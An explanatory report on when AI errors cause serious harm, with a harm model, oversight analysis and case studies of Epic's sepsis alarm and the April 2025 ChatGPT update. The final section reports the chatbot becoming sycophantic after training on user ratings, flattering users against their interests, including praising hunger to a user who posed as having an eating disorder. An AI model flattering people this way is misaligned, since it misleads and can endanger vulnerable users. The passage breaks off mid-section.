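# When AI errors become serious harms: premature deployment, delegated authority and unchecked output

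## How an AI error turns into a serious harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that produce predictions, text, recommendations or actions, usually after learning patterns from large amounts of data. All of them make errors. A music service suggests a song the listener doesn't want, a phone transcribes a word incorrectly, and a medical program flags a healthy patient as ill. Most of these errors do little damage, because someone ignores or corrects the output or because little depends on it. A minority do serious damage, and this has happened in hospitals, welfare offices, courts, police forces and software companies, and on the roads.

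An error and a harm are separate events. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding when an AI system may go into use, builds on this distinction: a safeguard can stop a failure before it reaches anyone. Harm can also arise without an error, when a system does what its owners intended or when somebody misuses it, but those problems have different remedies.

Whether an AI error causes serious harm depends heavily on three conditions. *Premature deployment* means putting a system into real use before evidence shows it is fit for that task, place and population. *Delegated authority* means letting a system's output take effect as a decision or action without a separate human decision. *Unchecked output* is output that people act on without a check that could catch its errors.

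A welfare office might use AI to handle housing benefit claims. The system could draft refusal letters for a caseworker, recommend which claims to refuse, or send the refusals itself. Even a system that only drafts letters is deployed prematurely if the office tests it only on pensioners, whose incomes barely change from month to month, and then uses it for people with irregular wages.

Now suppose the testing was thorough and the office lets the system send refusals without a caseworker deciding. This is delegated authority, but the output can still be checked well, for example by a separate program that holds back any refusal where the tax record shows an income under the limit. Unchecked output can also occur when a person is nominally in charge. A caseworker might read a recommendation to refuse, see a fluent summary but no payslips, and sign. The caseworker made the decision but had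 no way to tell from the screen that the system had misread an income.

Delegation matters more now that AI systems can operate other software. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that a small misreading that once produced a wrong sentence can now modify data or start a process that nobody can reverse. They propose that the model only suggest actions, and that something outside the model authorise them.

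### A simple model of harm

A product of five terms gives a rough picture of how these conditions work:

expected harm = uses × error rate × share of outputs acted on × share of errors not caught × severity

*Severity* is how much damage an error does once someone acts on it, including how hard the damage is to undo. The share acted on and the share not caught should both be measured among wrong outputs only, since people may well act on those less often than on correct ones. Premature deployment leaves the error rate unknown. Delegated authority pushes the share acted on towards 100%, and unchecked output does the same to the share not caught.

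In a hypothetical welfare office, an AI drafts letters to claimants. If the system is advisory, caseworkers use, say, one draft in ten and check the ones they use. If it is automatic, every letter goes out, and an error is caught only if the claimant calls before the payment stops.

| | Advisory | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
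| Share acted on | 10% | 100% |
| Share of those errors caught | 90% | 5% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 950 |

Both versions run on the same software with the same accuracy, so the 95-fold gap comes entirely from what happens after an error. Halving the automatic version's error rate might take engineers a year, and 475 errors would still get through.

Srivastava and Sah (2026) give the closest published version of this model in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They multiply the probability of failure by the probability that a failure turns into harm and by the average severity. The second term covers both whether a failure is acted on and whether it is caught. Their scale for decision authority has three levels, in which the human decides, the human approves, or the system decides. In their made-up example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month and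 the system fails on 3% of them. If 85% of failures run through without intervention, the lender has 25.5 incidents a month. If reviewers stop all but 15%, it has 4.5.

From this, Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight. Their main historical case doesn't fully support this. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed software that reactivated old code, and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff halted it. Using the probabilities Srivastava and Sah assign to the case, better oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, while better testing would have cut it to $45 million. They inferred those probabilities from a single event, so neither result deserves much weight. But their model gives no general reason to favour oversight over accuracy. The better investment depends on how large each term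 in the model is and how much it costs to reduce.

Multiplying by an average severity also hides the difference between many small errors and one large one. Ten thousand errors costing €10 each and one error costing €100,000 come to the same expected harm, but few people would regard them as the same problem. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate severe-but-plausible scenario for any high-consequence use, even when the average is favourable. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar position from an analysis of 774 AI cases. Frequent mild errors can be acceptable, as in translation, and so can severe ones if they are rare enough. Errors that are severe and also hard to detect and repair can make an idea unworkable before development begins.

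How serious an AI error is depends as much on the setting as on the software. A wrong date that would be a nuisance in a draft newsletter can make a claimant lose the right to appeal if it appears in a benefit refusal. Legislators also consider the setting, as in the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk.

### Where the model misleads

The multiplication gives the average number of errors, but software errors are often linked, so many can occur at once. If the welfare office's system has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule, and misreading it makes all 100,000 letters wrong, the expected number of errors is still 1,000, as in the table. But either none of the letters will be wrong or all of them will. The average is the same whether or not errors are linked, while any estimate of the worst case depends on how they are linked.

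Combined checks also catch fewer errors when they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose one check misses 10% of errors and a second misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, 2% of errors get past both. If the second check misses everything the first one misses, 10% get past both and the second check adds nothing. Srivastava recommends assuming only that the true figure is between zero and 10% until a test shows that the checks fail independently.

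Having one AI model check another, a popular idea, works less well when the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, on thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Those models are now well behind the best, but the more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind across 568 questions. Some of that correlation is to be expected, because all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction when something unlikely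 happens.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a general form of this objection. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither influences the other. This is a fair point about the cause of the agreement, but the cause hardly matters to someone relying on the second model as a check, because a model that makes the same errors as the first won't catch them.

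Shared errors can also repeatedly affect the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. Around a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, about 0.3% would have got none. Every firm was filling the same job, and some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit for it, so the gap doesn't measure error alone. But it does show that having twenty firms to apply to gives an applicant little protection if the firms' software ranks people similarly.

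A system's error rate also depends on the mix of cases it handles. If the welfare system gets 0.5% of routine claims and 10.5% of unusual ones wrong, its overall error rate is 1% when 5% of claims are unusual. If a factory closes and unusual claims rise to 20%, the error rate rises to 2.5%, with no change to the software. Srivastava and Sah assume for their mathematics that the failure rate doesn't depend on how much an organisation automates. They concede that this assumption can fail, since an automated system may handle more cases and therefore more unusual ones.

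*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) starts from the constraint that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs cannot exceed the reviewers' available hours. Beyond that limit, reviewers leave some items unread or read all of them less carefully. Suppose they catch 90% of the errors in the items they examine properly, and volume doubles while staffing stays the same, so they can examine only half the items. If 1,000 errors used to arrive and 100 got past, now 2,000 arrive and 1,100 get past, eleven times as many. Reviewers still catch 900 errors, so an office that tracks only the errors it catches would notice no change.

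Naito presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but there is evidence for the basic mechanism. When promotions cut the hours patent examiners were allowed per application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the average validity of those patents fell. Reviewers also miss a disproportionate share of errors when errors are rare, so making a system more accurate can make the review of its output less reliable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when a system repeatedly asks for approval, decision fatigue can turn approving into a reflex.

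### Two calculations for judging evidence

A system that raises alarms or finds matches can look excellent in testing and still be wrong most times it speaks up. Three quantities explain this. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a system flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. *Prevalence* is how common real cases are among the people it examines. Together they determine the *positive predictive value*, the share of a system's alarms or matches that are correct. Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, give the formula:

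positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The fraction is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms. Germany's public health institute calculated it for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, an example that Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) repeat in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*. When 0.05% of people are infected, 50 of every 100,000 people tested have the infection, and 40 of them test positive. About 2,000 of the 99,950 uninfected people (2%) also test positive, so only 2.0% of the positives are correct. When 10% of people are infected, about 81.6% of the positives are correct.

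So a predictive value measured in one place does not carry over to another. Values from studies that deliberately recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people carry over especially badly. In such a study, the coronavirus test would have a predictive value of about 97.6%. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between settings, but they too can shift with the mix of patients.

People find this hard, including people whose jobs depend on it. Hefter and colleagues cite earlier research in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a breast cancer version of the problem wrong. In their own small online survey, 30 physicians did not do significantly better than 56 students. Part of the difficulty is that the survey gave percentages, and many people do better with counts like the 40 and the 2,000 above. Still, a hospital or police force that buys a system based on its sensitivity may have little idea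 how many of its alarms will be false.

The other calculation concerns tests that find no failures. If a system fails at rate p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a test of n trials would have at least a 95% chance of producing a failure.

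If the welfare office checks 300 letters and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be 1%, which would mean 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 letters. Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 clean trials to show a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Showing that a system is ten times safer therefore takes about ten times as many trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that when a harm is rare enough, no feasible number of clean independent trials is informative. An organisation facing rare but grave errors therefore also needs other safeguards, such as limits on what the system may do.

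The rule's assumptions tend to fail in ways that make a system look safer than it is. Three hundred test letters about variations on ten claimants amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials. Ying and colleagues show the same problem in data on infants' eyes. Treating one child's two eyes as independent makes the results look more certain than they are, although the effect was slight with only two eyes per child. The trials must also resemble real use, and somebody has to be looking for the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging evidence on the side effects of treatments, suggests asking, when a study reports zero events, how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

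### Review before and after

People check AI outputs in two basic ways. In *prior review*, a person approves each output before it takes effect. In *retrospective review*, a person examines all or a sample of the outputs afterward.

Prior review can spare even the first claimant a wrongful refusal, but it takes time on every case, so it is limited by the capacity problem above. Retrospective review comes too late to prevent that refusal, but it can stop the fault from recurring. It can also reduce the severity of the harm if the office restores the money before the rent is due. Reviewing a sample is likely to catch common faults but can easily miss rare ones. A random sample of 300 letters has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of letters, but only about a 3% chance if the fault affects one letter in 10,000. Because retrospective review happens after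 the decision takes effect, it suits decisions that the office can undo.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Experiments have repeatedly found it, and Kasneci and Kasneci note that adding explanations to the output does not reliably prevent it.

They use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally assigned but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Approval rates cannot reveal this, because a reviewer who passes 99% of outputs may be supervising a very good system or may have stopped reading. A better test is to slip known errors into the ordinary workload and count how many the reviewer catches. Srivastava would not count human oversight as a safeguard without a measurement of this kind.

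### The cost of waiting

We have so far considered the harm a system does but not the harm of going without it, which is a serious omission. While an office tests its software, claims wait, and some claimants can't pay their rent. A delayed medical tool might have caught illnesses that doctors missed. Review costs money that could pay for something else, and a service that needs a professional's approval at each step may never reach people who have no access to one. These losses are easy to overlook because they leave no faulty output.

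An AI system should therefore be compared with what people do without it. For each case, Saxena and colleagues asked whether the AI consistently or frequently added risk compared with the situation before it. Srivastava also measures loss against a stated baseline and notes that the result can be negative, meaning the system prevents more loss than it causes.

The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. The automatic letter system let 950 errors through, far more than the advisory version's 10. But suppose the office had no AI, its caseworkers wrongly refused 2% of 100,000 claims, and colleagues caught 40% of those mistakes. That would leave 1,200 wrongful refusals and a longer queue. Compared with that, the automatic system is an improvement, and an official who blocked it for its 950 errors would make things worse.

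Naito disputes this argument for high-stakes fields, saying that the absolute number of serious failures is what matters, and that it rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. This objection is strong where AI itself generates the extra volume, as when it writes large numbers of patent applications. It is weaker for welfare claims, because their number depends on how many people need help, and a person or a machine has to decide every claim.

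The harm done by delay does not excuse a lack of evidence, however. Claiming that a system beats the status quo requires error rates for both on the same kind of cases, and when a system is deployed prematurely, its own error rate is missing. The comparison also has to include how errors cluster. Twelve hundred mistakes scattered among dozens of caseworkers are easier to survive and correct than 950 that all fall on self-employed claimants in the same week. Full automation is also rarely the only alternative to doing nothing. The office could send approvals automatically and leave refusals to a caseworker, which would shorten the queue for most claimants and keep a person deciding the cases where a mistake could make someone lose their home.

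## A sepsis alarm installed in hundreds of hospitals before independent testing

Hospitals have for years used AI in an advisory role, to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis affects 1.7 million US adults a year, of whom about 270,000 die, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate fit many other illnesses, so doctors often can't be sure of the diagnosis. Treatment with antibiotics and fluids works better the sooner it starts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay to a 4% rise in mortality. An alarm that went off a few hours before doctors noticed anything could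 save many lives, so waiting for evidence risked preventable deaths.

Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using data already in the electronic record. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert. A doctor or nurse then decides what to do, so hospitals did not delegate authority to the software. But hundreds of hospitals deployed version 1 prematurely, before anyone had adequately tested it outside the company.

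### How Epic built version 1

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item in a patient's record, such as a laboratory result or a medication, by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score. The penalty discourages large weights during training, which makes the model less likely to pick up coincidences in the data. Epic calculated the weights from more than 400,000 hospital visits and stays at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

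To train a model like this, a developer has to label which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan physician, criticises both choices in an interview with Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. And a model trained on the time of intervention predicts when clinicians will notice sepsis, so it is little help with the patients they overlook.

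Epic also included antibiotics among the predictors. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. If the order pushes the score over the threshold, the alert arrives after the doctor has acted, but a simple accuracy test can still count it as a successful prediction. This is called label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs, and it makes a model look more useful in testing than it is.

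### The Michigan tests

*External validation* means testing a system on data from places and people not used to build it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 this way on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan's academic hospital in 2018 and 2019. The main measure was *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The Michigan team found 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

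Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. If they re-evaluated patients at every high score, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 to find one case.

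These figures still overstate how useful the alarm was, because doctors were already treating most of the patients it found. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. An early warning might therefore have made a difference for roughly 870 patients. The alarm identified about one in five of them and raised 38 alerts for each one it identified.

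Epic disputed the study in a statement. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases. Epic also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Raising the threshold would have cut false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than the 67% of cases it missed in the study. The threshold can't explain the 0.63 for discrimination, a measure that compares patients' scores directly and doesn't depend on where a hospital sets the alarm. The Michigan threshold was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

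Epic had a better argument about the definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis has no single accepted definition, and that the current international one, Sepsis-3, did not exist when it developed version 1. Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, two years before the release. Singh agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. The choice of definition can change the result. When Dutta and colleagues later tested version 2 on one set of patients under three definitions, its discrimination was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may therefore come from the definition. But hospitals want an alarm for patients whose sepsis the staff have not yet noticed, and a definition that dates the onset of sepsis from when staff act cannot measure how well an alarm finds those patients.

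A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), measured it more directly. It recalculated version 1's accuracy for 77,582 hospitalisations after discarding scores from progressively earlier points in the stay.

| Scores counted | Discrimination | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
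| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Before the first such order, the score predicted sepsis no better than chance.

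Label leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Early in a stay the record holds less information, so any model will do worse. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its discrimination also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That suggests perhaps 0.09 of version 1's 0.15 drop came from having to predict earlier with less data, though doctors get no useful warning whatever the cause.

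Studies elsewhere also found that the Epic model performed worse than the company had claimed. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis that put the model's average discrimination at 0.65, below the range Epic had given. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, which is true, but the findings still apply to hospitals that run those models.

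One public health system in Houston switched on version 1 in December 2022, eighteen months after the first Michigan study and after Epic had released a replacement. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the following year's 145,885 emergency visits. The warning interrupted staff when they opened the patient's chart. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. Over the hospital stay, 31% of patients with alerts had sepsis, but in half of those cases the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

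### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, a series of small decision trees that each correct some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, under which a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens by a set amount around the time of a suspected infection. A hospital can retrain version 2 on its own past patients.

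*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four US health systems. All four had retrained the model locally, and the scores came from live use. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60% at each one.

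| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Discrimination | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Flagged scores per true case, four-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Version 2 was a large improvement over version 1, performing better at every site and threshold. Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had a discrimination of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2's discrimination was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

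Most alerts were still false. We can calculate Michigan's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, from the other numbers in its column. Out of 10,000 encounters, 410 involve sepsis, and at 60% sensitivity the model flags 246 of them. It also flags 17% of the 9,590 encounters without sepsis, or about 1,630. So 246 of 1,876 alerts are correct, which is 13%. If the model had MetroHealth's specificity of 0.96 at Michigan, it would raise only 384 false alerts, and 39% of alerts would be correct. MetroHealth reaches only 20% because sepsis is less than half as common there.

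The figure in the bottom row of the table is much worse because it counts scores, not patients. The model produces four scores an hour, and a flagged score counts as correct only if sepsis begins within the next four hours. A patient whose score stays high for a day before sepsis begins will generate dozens of "false" flags, so sixty-nine flagged scores per true case doesn't mean sixty-nine healthy patients were flagged. Over the whole hospital stay, there were four to eight flagged patients per true case.

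The 60% sensitivity may be too generous, for two reasons. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of all cases there. Some of the excluded patients were presumably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alarm. The study also treated an infection as suspected only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed would therefore count as not having it, so this kind of study can't count the patients an alarm could help most.

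By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Switching takes some work. Staff at Mass General Brigham, the Boston health system that Dutta and colleagues studied, had to match the model's inputs to local records and train it on about 250,000 encounters. But it is hard to see a good reason to keep using version 1 three years after the release of a version that is better on every measure.

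### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* sets in when staff see so many unhelpful alerts that they start to dismiss them all, including the correct ones. False alarms also take attention away from other patients and can lead doctors to give antibiotics to people who don't need them.

The usual remedy is to silence further alerts on a patient for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that silencing can also suppress correct alerts. They ran version 2 at three hospitals near Boston, without local retraining and without showing staff the scores. Its discrimination was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest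 score, but 0.62 when judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A simulated eight-hour silence lowered the hourly figure to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and a correct alert can then fall within the silence.

Length of stay explains part of the gap between 0.86 and 0.62. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them, while those with sepsis typically stayed almost a week. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84, rather than 0.62, for individual scores over the same eight-hour horizon. Local training probably helped their model, though the two teams also calculated the figure differently.

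### Why each hospital needs its own threshold

Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory had to set it at 37. The thresholds can differ because the score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. After local retraining, the same score may correspond to different risks at two hospitals.

The patients differ too. Michigan's and Oregon's data came from large referral centres, where patients are sicker and more of them develop sepsis after days in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops on a ward is harder to predict because many other patients there also have abnormal readings. Dutta and colleagues saw the same pattern within a single health system, where discrimination was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.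 When sepsis patients don't stand out clearly, a hospital has to set the threshold low to catch most of them, which causes more false alarms.

A threshold borrowed from elsewhere can therefore miss too many cases or raise too many false alarms. Epic recommended 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2. At Michigan, that threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and staff might never know, because a missed case produces no alert. At Emory, it would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms than the table shows. Even one health system may need several thresholds. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

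The remedy is *local validation*, testing the system on the hospital's own patients before relying on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend it and note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without it. The safest way is to run the model without alerting staff, as Mass General Brigham did, and compare its scores with what happened to the patients.

A large hospital can do this test quickly. With 300 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. At the rates in the four-system study, Michigan would collect 300 cases in about four weeks and MetroHealth in about nine. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together recorded 102 cases in five and a half months, so they would need about sixteen months to reach 300 between them. Small hospitals would do better to pool their data with similar hospitals than to adopt a big academic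 centre's threshold. Every hospital also has to repeat the test when the software, the patients or the way staff work changes.

### How the alarm reached wards without federal review

US law treats some medical software as a medical device, which puts it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can require the agency's clearance or approval before sale. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took certain decision-support software out of that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet to be exempt:

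- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
- It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

A sepsis score fits the first three criteria fairly well. It is doubtful that a proprietary formula meets the fourth, but when Epic released version 1 in 2018, the FDA had published only a first draft of its guidance on how it would interpret the law. It did not issue the final guidance until September 2022. Until then, developers could interpret the exemption themselves, and a hospital that already used Epic's records could turn the alarm on without buying or installing much else. Wong, Otles and colleagues blamed this ease of integration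 and "loose federal regulations" for the model's spread.

The 2022 guidance denied the exemption to software that supports time-critical decisions. The January 2026 revision removed that line, but urgent alarms are still not exempt, though some readers concluded that they were. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the FDA moved the restriction to the fourth condition, reasoning that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. One of the FDA's examples of software that remains a device predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis in the next few hours seems to belong in the same category, and a summary by the CITI Program, a research-training provider, lists sepsis alerts there. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision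 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision does not fundamentally change the agency's approach, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a cut in regulation.

Guidance is not binding, however, so this reading does not by itself remove any hospital's alarm. The four conditions also do not directly cover accuracy. They concern whether a clinician could catch the software's mistakes, so an inaccurate program can meet them if clinicians can inspect its reasoning. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe their data and validation results so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their patients. That would help only if the results measured the right thing, and Epic based its figures for version 1 on its own definition of sepsis.

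The FDA can review this kind of product and has authorised at least one other AI tool for predicting sepsis. Federal review would have required someone to examine the evidence for version 1 before hundreds of hospitals used it. Hospitals would still have needed to validate the tool locally, because national reviewers could not have determined that Michigan should set its threshold at 14.

### Whether patients did better

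Accuracy studies can't show whether a sepsis alarm helps patients. An accurate alarm helps a patient only if staff respond to it and treat sooner than they would have anyway, and even an inaccurate one could help by making staff more alert to sepsis in general. The four-system study was not intended to measure deaths.

Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes with Epic's model. It compared patients at a single centre before and after the centre introduced version 1, and the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. Epic cited results from the same health system in its defence in 2021 and said its software had helped save thousands of lives.

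The study's weakness is that it identified sepsis patients from billing codes. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis a month and 24 of those patients die. It then launches an alarm along with a campaign about sepsis, and staff start recording 50 milder cases that they would previously have recorded as simple infections. Two of those patients die. The recorded death rate has fallen from 24% to 17%, although the hospital has not saved anyone. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* describes something like this happening with a different AI system. After that system's launch, the share of stays with a sepsis code rose from 2.6% to 4.5%, while an automated count of likely sepsis cases stayed at 9.2%.

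Other sepsis alarms have somewhat better evidence. A study of TREWS, a rival system, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. But quick responses were not randomly assigned, and clinicians may have responded faster on well-staffed wards or to patients whose illness was easier to recognise. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) studied children in two emergency departments. After the alarm went live, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, although the difference for antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance. The death rate fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of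 1,114), which could easily be due to chance.

We therefore don't know whether version 1 reduced deaths overall, increased them or made no difference. None of these studies identifies a patient who died because of it. Hospitals that still run version 1 could help test version 2 by switching to it in random order and comparing deaths among all admitted patients, since changes in how hospitals code sepsis would not distort that figure. The test would need many hospitals because even a good alarm would prevent only a small share of all deaths.

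## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025

Hospitals could have tested Epic's sepsis alarm on their own patients before relying on it. Companies provide consumer chatbots directly to users, so no intermediary can run such a test. OpenAI is both the *developer* of ChatGPT, which builds the system, and the *deployer*, which puts it to use. An update reaches the public as soon as OpenAI decides it is ready.

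In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and began withdrawing it four days later because the update had made the chatbot *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them against their own interest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a worse example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT gave them affirmations praising hunger.

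In conversations like these, the chatbot has no delegated authority, since the user decides what to do. But its output is close to unchecked, because only the user reviews it, and the user is being flattered, often alone, and already inclined to believe it.

### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company updates a model. Engineers take a model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

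The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memories of past conversations. Each change alone had looked beneficial to OpenAI, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

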